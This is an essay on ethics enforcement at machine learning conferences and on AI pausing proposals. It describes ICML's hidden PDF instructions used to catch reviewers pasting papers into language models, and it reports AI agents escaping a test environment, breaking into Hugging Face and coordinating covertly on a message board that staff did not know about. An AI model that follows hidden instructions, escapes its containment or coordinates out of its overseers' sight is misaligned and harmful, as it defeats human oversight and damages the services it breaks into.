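In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the same statements. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, ahead of bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Efficiency is usually a selling point, and authors often did not explain what it would mean for society. Most authors probably wrote the statement near the end of the project, since they described the project's effects in retrospect. NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was already at a late stage, so 2020 was a poor test of whether writing a statement changes the research.

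After impact statements became optional in 2021, only 32.9% of papers had one. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied a random sample of 231 in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. In 26 of them (11%) the authors proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five (2.2%) they had carried one out. One of those five teams named the energy needed to train large models as the harm and offered its own faster algorithm as the remedy, though it presumably wanted to publish the algorithm anyway.

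Many other authors left the responsibility to the people who would use the method, to their subfield or to future work. The checklist for *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) concedes that the work shares "the many risks of advancing AI" but adds that none is specific to it. The same is true of almost any paper that helps people build AI faster, and if that excuses each paper, nobody has to address their combined risk. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and adds that it has not addressed negative effects. These two examples don't show how common such answers are.

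Penalties get authors to write about ethics, but getting them to think about it is harder. USENIX Security made an ethics section mandatory for 2025, and its first cycle had a rejection rate of over 20%, mainly because of missing sections, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the NeurIPS checklist for making ethics look like bureaucracy, and suggests that conferences could collect ethics statements a week before the paper is due. Authors could write a better paragraph in that week, but they would not have time to collect new data.

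Ethics reviewers also tend to ask for more writing. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Reviewers recommended adding material in 66.7% of the reviews and removing it in 6.3%. A few requests went beyond the writing. One team agreed to replace a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and a reviewer asked another team to drop experiments on predicting whether people were attractive. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and, where the reviewer had suggested changes, were always willing to make at least some of them. But NeurIPS accepted nearly all these papers, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public.

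### Following flagged papers after rejection

Authors have good reason to promise changes while a reviewer can still raise their score. Nishi and colleagues studied what authors did once reviewers could no longer do so. They used ICLR's public records because NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

A study of 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged by ticking a box, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. All the flagged submissions were from 2022 or later because the study's 2021 data contained no flags.

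The researchers then checked whether those papers had reappeared. Authors often change a paper's title, co-authors or scope, so the team searched OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, for combinations of titles, surnames and terms from the abstracts. They narrowed the 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each pair and kept 446 as genuine resubmissions. For each one, they compared the parts of the old and new versions that were relevant to the reviewer's concern.

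| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the limitations or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows total 76 papers, or 17%, in which the change went beyond wording. Some authors added safety evaluations or removed details that identified people. Others reported consent or approval from a review board, or changed how they would release their data.

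To look for reasons, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. At least once, that reviewer gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or 5, so the authors had more to gain from answering the technical complaints. Authors often conceded part of the ethical criticism in their replies but left the concession out of the later version of the paper.

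The researchers also invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics. Another rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". The third cut the part that reviewers focused on and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling, yet still called the central criticism "really about my presentation". The extent of that new work suggests that authors' own accounts can understate what review led them to do.

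### How far to trust the 17%

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the researchers could not confirm a later version for 1,411 (76%) of the 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. Some of these teams may have given up because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect of all. Others may have given up because the paper was weak, or published a version that the search missed. Many may still be revising, since 44% of all flagged papers came from 2026. The share of the 1,857 that changed course would be 80% if all of these teams had dropped their projects because of the flag and 4% if none had changed anything, though neither extreme is believable.

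The study also has no comparison group. Researchers revise unflagged papers after rejection too, and some would add a safety test or remove personal details without an ethical complaint. If 10% of similar unflagged papers had been changed in these ways, the flags would account for only seven of the 17 percentage points. In six of the 25 histories, the practice in question already existed, so the apparent change could be only a better description of it in a later version.

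Other problems with the result make ethics review look worse than it should. A flag can be mistaken, as NeurIPS's ethics reviewers often found in 2021, and authors who ignored such a flag did nothing wrong. If a reviewer asked only for a fuller discussion of harms, authors who rewrote that discussion complied fully.

Many of the authors may also have received no ethics review beyond the flag, because at least in 2023, ICLR sent only some flagged papers to its ethics committee. The study therefore mostly measures what happens after one ordinary reviewer flags a paper. It also leaves out accepted papers, over which a conference has the most leverage because it can make acceptance conditional on changes.

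Four researchers labelled the papers and met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. They expect similar patterns at NeurIPS and ICML, which review papers in much the same way, though they have no data from either.

Even so, this is the best evidence available on whether flags change research. It is fairly strong evidence that the research behind a flagged paper usually looks the same when the paper comes back, but much weaker evidence about ethics review as a whole.

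### Which projects people start

In 2021, Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether impact statements had changed anyone's research agenda. They suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether concerns from one year's statements appeared in the next year's work. Evidence of that kind is still scarce. A student who drops an idea because reviewers might object leaves no submission to study. Historians know that Pollack's telephone call led Berg to postpone an experiment, but they know this only because the case became famous.

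Funders are better placed to observe this effect because they see proposals before the work begins. The US National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission's Horizon 2020 programme have all asked applicants about impact. But Prunkl and colleagues point out that these questions tend to stress public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

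A funder could test the effect of ethics review by sending a random half of its promising proposals through it and comparing what the two groups of researchers did over the next few years. That would supply the comparison group that the ICLR study lacks, though it would not cover people who never applied.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tried reviewing AI projects before releasing grant money. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran. They saw a gap because US rules bar institutional review boards from considering the long-range effects of applying research, so most AI projects at the university went ahead without a review of those effects.

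Applicants to Stanford's AI institute submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the research's risks to society and how the team will address them in its design. The institute first selects proposals on merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and asks some teams to respond or revise. The institute makes the final decision and releases the money only after the process ends.

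The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and ten of the 35 seeking small ones, and it eventually supported every project.

In a survey of the small-grant teams, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and *Ethics and Society Review*, the published version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Of the sixteen researchers who also gave interviews, four could name a concrete change, one of whom had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the process to shape their work, and five reported no change. The last had already collected the data but thought the panel's advice might otherwise have made a difference.

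These are researchers' own accounts, and nobody measured their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied to the programme because of the ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. Still, an account that names a changed research question is better evidence than a ticked box on a survey.

Individual reviews had mixed results. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work, a technology that oppressive employers or governments could misuse. The panel asked for specific design features, and the review came early enough to change the design, but the panel accepted a promise to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper. In a third case, the panel worried that governments might use satellite-image models for surveillance, and objected that merely naming the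 danger "does not carry teeth". It then let the project through without requiring a reply.

By November 2024, Stanford's review programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation that deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of projects. NeurIPS reviewers flagged only 3.8% of papers for any reason in 2023. The two figures measure different things, since a panel can note a risk without considering it serious. Stanford's panel also reads every proposal with harm in mind, which may explain part of the gap.

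One team in the programme planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing its statement, the team realised that someone could use the software to find poisons. The team offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor what people did with the tool. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Their request for help led the panel to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Conference reviewers would have seen the problem only after the software was built.

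If no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel tells the funder that the risks outweigh the benefits. Stanford HAI's letter does not say how often that has happened, so it is hard to know whether the panel has ever stopped a project.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review process does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can still seek funding elsewhere. A determined team could avoid review in the same way. The NIH's conditions on recombinant DNA research were much harder to avoid because the agency funded most of the field.

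### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues propose that when authors resubmit a paper to another conference, they confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag. The authors would state the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern, and the new conference could reach its own conclusion. The ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier submission.

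In 2021, two NeurIPS committees read the same papers but rarely flagged the same ones for ethical concerns, so authors who ignore a concern can reasonably hope that nobody will raise it again.

The extra work could be considerable. ICLR had 1,100 flagged papers in 2026. If three-quarters were rejected or withdrawn, as in the study as a whole, about 820 could be resubmitted elsewhere. Perhaps a quarter of those would be, judging by the matches found in the study, though the true share is probably higher. If each ethics reviewer took five papers, conferences would need between 40 and 164 reviewers to handle the resulting 200 to 820 resubmissions. ICML had 56 ethics reviewers for its entire 2026 meeting.

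Those reviewers would also have to decide whether authors had dealt with the concern, and Bengio and colleagues reported that ethics reviewers needed clearer expectations on that point. Shared ethics policies across venues, which *Reflection, Education, Consistency* recommends for security conferences, would help. Without them, a student whose paper was flagged by mistake could have to answer the same concern at several conferences, each with different standards for resolving it.

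Some authors would hide their flags. A conference could check ICLR's public records, but NeurIPS and ICML would have to share confidential ones. Software could suggest matches, but people would need to confirm them, since Nishi and colleagues read their 601 best matches and discarded about a quarter. Authors could also avoid the rule by sending the paper to a journal or leaving it as a preprint.

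Despite these costs, the proposal is worth trying, starting with a few serious categories such as dangerous capabilities and research on people without their consent. This limit would keep the number of cases manageable and spare most authors from answering again for a trivial or mistaken flag.

### Reviewing projects earlier

Nishi and colleagues also propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data or experiments. This would address the timing problem, but it would take far more work. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers in 2025, roughly 130 times the number of proposals that Stanford's panel reviewed in about five years. Bernstein and colleagues thought that even growing from 40 proposals to 100 or 400 would require changes. They estimated that a first screening by staff or junior researchers could halve the faculty's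 load, but half of NeurIPS's submissions would still be more than 10,000 projects.

Authors could also file the early form after finishing the experiments, and a conference would have trouble detecting this. Teams racing to publish would be reluctant to show their plans to reviewers who might be rivals. If the early reviewers objected, the conference could only threaten to reject the paper later, whereas Stanford's institute can withhold funding.

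Early review therefore suits funders and employers better than conferences. Bernstein and colleagues reported interest from industry and suggested that companies could require a similar review before approving a new intern or staff member. At a frontier developer, requiring review before granting computing time would probably be more effective, because a team cannot train a large model without that time. But the company would be reviewing projects it hoped to profit from.

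## Which rules conferences have enforced

Machine learning conferences rarely reject a paper because the research could do harm, but they have punished many violations of other rules. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. In early 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because each had an author who had used a language model for a review after agreeing not to.

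### Hidden phrases at ICML

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use language models, which can write a plausible review in seconds. ICML banned reviewers from using them in 2025. For 2026, the organisers surveyed reviewers and then wrote two policies. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand a paper or polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

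*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers assigned the conservative policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or were willing to accept either policy. Kim and colleagues, however, mention 486 more reviewers, recruited during the reviewing period, who had to follow it. The reviewing website repeated the assigned policy beside every paper.

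The organisers caught violators by hiding an instruction in each paper's PDF, in text that people could not see. They picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, and added an instruction for any language model reading the file to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the model's answer would therefore submit both phrases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

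The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, 398 of whom were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who must review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they held that role. The other 108 reviewers did not hold it for any active paper, so ICML removed only their reviews. ICML also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

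The organisers took several precautions against false accusations. They did not use software that guesses from style whether AI wrote a text. The odds of picking any given pair of phrases were less than one in ten billion, and a person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer was only commenting on the hidden text. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy.

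The penalty is harder to defend than the evidence, because co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their papers. ICML had warned authors in its *Peer-review Ethics* that a reviewer's neglect of duty can lead to the rejection of every paper with that person's name on it. This rule might encourage co-authors to monitor one another, although they cannot see each other's confidential reviews. The better argument for it is that discarding only the review would barely punish the reviewer.

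ICML also forbids authors to hide instructions to language models in their papers, as the organisers did. The ban is meant to stop authors from manipulating a model, for instance to get a favourable review, so the organisers did not go against its purpose. But people knew about the trick for almost the whole reviewing period, and anyone who knew could avoid it.

The organisers went ahead even though area chairs had to find replacement reviewers and some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the conference, reported the same totals months later, so complaints evidently did not lead to many reversals.

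### How many reviewers obeyed

In July 2026 Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers and area chairs anonymously and received 1,486 responses. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught, so all 165 had escaped detection. If the 732 respondents were typical of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy, ICML caught fewer than one in five violators. The share caught could be lower still, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule even anonymously.

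The ban changed behaviour. ICML randomly assigned about 1,900 reviewers who would accept either policy to the ban (the "conservative" policy) or the permissive policy, and Kim and colleagues ran a sample of their reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 48% of reviews from the conservative group as human-written, against 35% from the permissive group. Pangram makes mistakes, but it should make similar ones in both groups, so the gap of 13 percentage points is more reliable than either figure. Among reviewers who had not used a language model and explained why, 62% cited the policy, which was the most common reason. Many reviewers therefore complied more because they accepted the rule than because they feared getting caught.

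The permissive policy was even harder to enforce. Of the 425 reviewers who said they had worked under it, 155 (36.5%) reported doing something it explicitly prohibited, such as asking a model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. ICML punished none of them. The policy allowed reviewers to upload papers to a model, so a hidden phrase in a review did not prove a violation. That depended on what the reviewer had privately asked the model to do. Some respondents said they had not known exactly what was prohibited, and many blamed their workload.

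Breaking the ban may have done little damage to the selection of papers. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, ICML accepted 27.0% of those it randomly moved to the conservative policy and 26.5% of the rest. These figures compare the policies, not actual use of language models, which was common under both. Still, ICML imposed its largest known penalty without showing that the reviews were bad. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that they were judging only whether people had kept to an agreement, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

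Many survey respondents doubted that any such policy could last. Some called the hidden phrases "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around them. Others wanted conferences to provide their own language model and record how reviewers used it, or to punish bad reviews instead of policing reviewers' tools.

### AI-written position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new results. For 2026 the track's chairs required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Authors had to declare any AI use and confirm that they had followed the rule.

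On June 2, 2026, the chairs announced that they would reject 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) and request evidence of compliance for another 123 (12.7%). They relied mainly on Pangram, which divides a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated text (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper's score is the share of passages that Pangram flags. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%, compared with 8.2% the year before.

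The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a long passage because of a few sentences, so they repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also took ten passages from papers written before ChatGPT, had a language model alter them in different ways, and tested Pangram on the results. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permissible or borderline changes, including heavy copy-editing and translation, but flagged those with clearly forbidden changes.

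| Score with shorter passages | Other evidence | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or left the question blank | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence by June 15 |

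For those 123 papers, authors had to produce an online version history showing that they had developed the ideas before using AI and that people had checked the text afterwards. An author who had written in an ordinary word processor without saving earlier drafts might have had no such history. Authors could not normally appeal the decisions on the other 178 papers.

This evidence is much weaker than ICML's. Pangram's reported false positive rate is below 0.1%, but the chairs used only ten passages to check which uses of AI it flags. Pangram could also miss offenders. When the chairs tested it on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, using the shorter passages, three scored below 90%. Using a co-author's other rejection as evidence is also risky, because one wrongful rejection can lead to another.

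The chairs accepted this risk because they thought authors who used AI heavily should have to prove that they had used it responsibly. ICLR chose a stricter standard of proof for its 2026 conference. It planned to use detection software only to pick out suspicious papers, and to punish authors only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist.

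### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Conferences have had less success with rules about the data that researchers use. Researchers used DukeMTMC, a collection of video of more than 2,000 people walking around Duke University's campus, to train software to follow a person from one camera to another. Duke withdrew it in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC or either of two collections of face photographs. They found that researchers kept using DukeMTMC and another withdrawn dataset, often through copies or new datasets derived from them.

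That finding describes a time when the large conferences had hardly any rules on the subject. NeurIPS has since searched submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets, and under its code of ethics, authors should not use them except to audit or criticise them. Software can now search thousands of papers for a banned name within minutes, but it can't easily detect a copy that someone has renamed or mixed with other data, and a conference has no power over the websites that host such copies. Public counts of papers rejected under the rule are hard to find, so it is unclear how much has changed.

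### The sanctions clause of March 2026

The reviewers and authors in these cases had little power over the conferences that punished them. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced a rule that would have excluded several large Chinese companies, but withdrew most of it four days later.

NeurIPS must obey American sanctions because the foundation that runs it is based in California. Its 2026 handbook, released on March 23, said the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution. The handbook appeared to exclude companies such as Huawei and SenseTime because it linked to an overly broad government search tool, according to The Wire China.

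News reports disagreed about how far the rule went. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS was explicitly linking submissions to sanctions for the first time. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) said the rule covered the list of Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations to whom NeurIPS may not provide any services. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had already barred those on that list and that the new rule went further. NeurIPS's explanation supports Baptista's account.

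Chinese scientific organisations reacted quickly. On March 25 the China Computer Federation called on the country's computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS or submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals, as Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026) reported. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

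The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, condemned the rule on March 26. The next day, it stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and stopped recognising papers from the 2026 conference as representative achievements when researchers apply for projects it funds (China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026)). Researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review any papers for NeurIPS that year (The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026)).

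Later on March 27, NeurIPS apologised. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and narrowed the rule to the Specially Designated Nationals list. The current rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still bars anyone on that list and anyone the conference reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with someone on it. (The page places the office that keeps the list in the State Department, when it is part of the Treasury.)

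It is hard to tell how much the boycott mattered. If the broad rule was a legal mistake, NeurIPS had good reason to correct it even without a boycott. But it did so within hours of losing Chinese travel funding, which suggests that pressure at least sped up the correction. NeurIPS kept only the part of the rule that American law requires. That is discouraging for voluntary rules on dangerous research, which a conference could drop if a large group of participants opposed them.

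The Wire China reported in April that, even after the rule ended, the China Association for Science and Technology was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair said that many colleagues would not submit because they feared seeming "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. National scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. NeurIPS had a lot to lose, since China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there the year before. These accounts come from interviews a few weeks after the dispute, too early to know how many people would eventually stay away.

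Some researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. That would free it from some American rules but put it under another country's laws. A government can also reverse a decision, as the US sanctions office did in 2004 with a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least have said whether it had asked for an exemption.

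### The cases compared

| Rule | Detection | Reach | Cost | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML's ban on language models in reviews | Strong evidence against careless users, but most violators escaped | Yes, through the reviewing system | Rejected papers for 398 reviewers, only lost reviews for 108 | Held |
| NeurIPS's limit on AI-written position papers | Software estimates, with some risk of error | Yes, all authors in the track | A rejected paper | The chairs allowed no ordinary appeal for 178 papers |
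| NeurIPS's rule on withdrawn datasets | Easy if the paper names the dataset, hard if it uses a renamed copy | Authors, but not those who host copies | Changes to the paper or possible rejection | Little public evidence |
| NeurIPS's broad sanctions rule | Easy when authors state where they work | Yes, at submission | Exclusion from the conference | Failed within four days |
| NeurIPS's narrower sanctions rule | Similar, though affiliations can be unclear | Yes, at submission | Exclusion from the conference | Held, because US law requires it |
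| Conference rules on harmful research | Weak, because reviewers often disagree | Authors who submit | Rejection is possible but very rare | Hardly tested |

### Why conduct is easier to judge than harm

The ICML organisers controlled almost everything they needed to enforce their ban. They supplied the PDFs, so they could plant the evidence, and they received the reviews in which it appeared. Reviewers had agreed to the rule in advance, and the organisers could determine whether a reviewer had broken it by checking the review for two phrases.

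Conferences can automate some penalties of this kind. In 2025 NeurIPS stopped authors with unfinished reviews from seeing the reviews of their own papers. Their co-authors also lost access, for up to the first five days of the period for replying to reviewers, according to *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues). The software only had to check whether a review had arrived.

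To reject a paper as dangerous, organisers have to predict how others will use it, the kind of question that split the bird flu board. A conference also needs its members' support to keep a penalty in place. Most researchers suffer from careless reviews and want organisers to act, but many would see a ban on a useful method as an attack on their own work.

The comparison is unfair to ethics review in some ways. NeurIPS's ethics reviewers aimed to educate authors, so they partly intended to reject few papers. The totals also depend on how many people break each rule. Thousands of ICML reviewers probably used a language model against the rules, while papers dangerous enough to reject may be rare. Most of the ICML reviewers who broke the ban apparently went unpunished, so the 497 rejections are better evidence of a willingness to punish than of effective control.

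The position papers also show that a conference can enforce an imprecise rule. "Substantially written by human authors" is a vague standard, but the chairs chose a measurement, set thresholds and accepted that they would make some mistakes. A conference could do something similar for a few kinds of dangerous research. If it required proof that authors had warned a software maker about a flaw, organisers could check for the proof without deciding how dangerous the flaw was. They would still miss papers whose authors described the work as something else, and a missed paper would matter more than a bad review at ICML, which the conference could delete before anyone relied on it.

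## Does the recombinant DNA example carry over to AI?

Machine learning conferences have punished careless reviewers, but they have hardly tried to stop dangerous research. People who think scientists could do more often point to the biologists of 1974. The argument from that example to AI has five premises:

1. Researchers see a danger before anyone else does.
2. They can agree on what to stop.
3. The people who would do the work are within reach of their peers.
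4. Peers can see a breach and make it costly.
5. A body with real power will take over the rules before the voluntary agreement wears out.

All five held reasonably well for recombinant DNA. In AI, the first premise is still mostly true, and the third has weakened the most.

### Who sees the danger first

Robert Pollack, who worked outside Paul Berg's laboratory, warned Berg about the SV40 experiment before anyone had done it. Berg told Discover that he was "at first annoyed and told him to go to hell", but then decided he could not be sure the experiment was safe.

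The AI researchers who can best see the danger work inside a few companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Outsiders have seen only some of what such models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

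Even insiders can miss a danger. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The biologists of 1974 worried about a hazard that nobody had observed, while OpenAI had an actual break-in to study but apparently missed the months of preparation that led up to it.

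Company employees are researchers too, and they have spoken up, which is enough to make the first premise true. But the Axios sources were anonymous and did not identify a particular training run. An outside scientist who read the report would not have known what to object to, whereas Pollack could telephone Berg about a specific experiment.

### Agreeing on what to stop

The 1974 letter named two narrow types of experiment. Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but these AI employees asked for something much less definite. They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) put the number of signers at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

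OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Neither the signers nor OpenAI named any work that should stop now.

Researchers outside the companies have not agreed either. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) until scientists had developed full safety and control mechanisms. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so a new survey might give a different result.

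Berg himself doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar. He explained why in *Nature* in 2008, and InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* mentions his doubts. He thought a similar meeting on embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops would probably end in bitterness, because the participants would have conflicting moral views and money at stake. The Asilomar organisers had kept such conflicts off the agenda. That would be harder in a meeting about the pace of AI, because companies sell the research that some people want to slow.

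Two proposals from November 2026 are more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can help build better AI. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Some of the people who spoke to Axios wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

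Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. One of the measures they suggested is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a text of *N* words and gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ. Its perplexity is then

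(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it picked at random from ten words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

A numerical limit would spare researchers some of the arguments that split the bird flu board, because anyone with the model and the test text could check the result. But companies would first have to agree on the text and how to divide it into words. Another problem is that perplexity measures ability, and two equally able models may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided on the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

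### Stopping alone

Developers who agree on a limit may still be unwilling to be the first to observe it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below show how much each values the result, with A's value first.

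| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. The biologists of 1974 faced a milder version of this problem because the front-runners had signed the letter.

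Companies nevertheless stopped some of their own work in 2026.

| Company and date | What it stopped | When it would continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | After improving security and monitoring, and gathering more evidence about the models' behaviour |
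| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | When confident that it had additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | In January 2027 |

In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and evidence that a new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported great cost and delays to the company's research. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the second pause, during which OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

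These pauses show that the numbers in the table can change. An accident can make racing look worse to the company that had it. Written rules may also help, since OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pausing if a model reached the level of risk it suspected in Astra. Investors showed no obvious objection to Anthropic's delay. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

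Still, none of the pauses bound a competitor. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The pauses were also small compared with the problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. Pachocki told reporters in August that the field needed tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries".

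### Who is within reach

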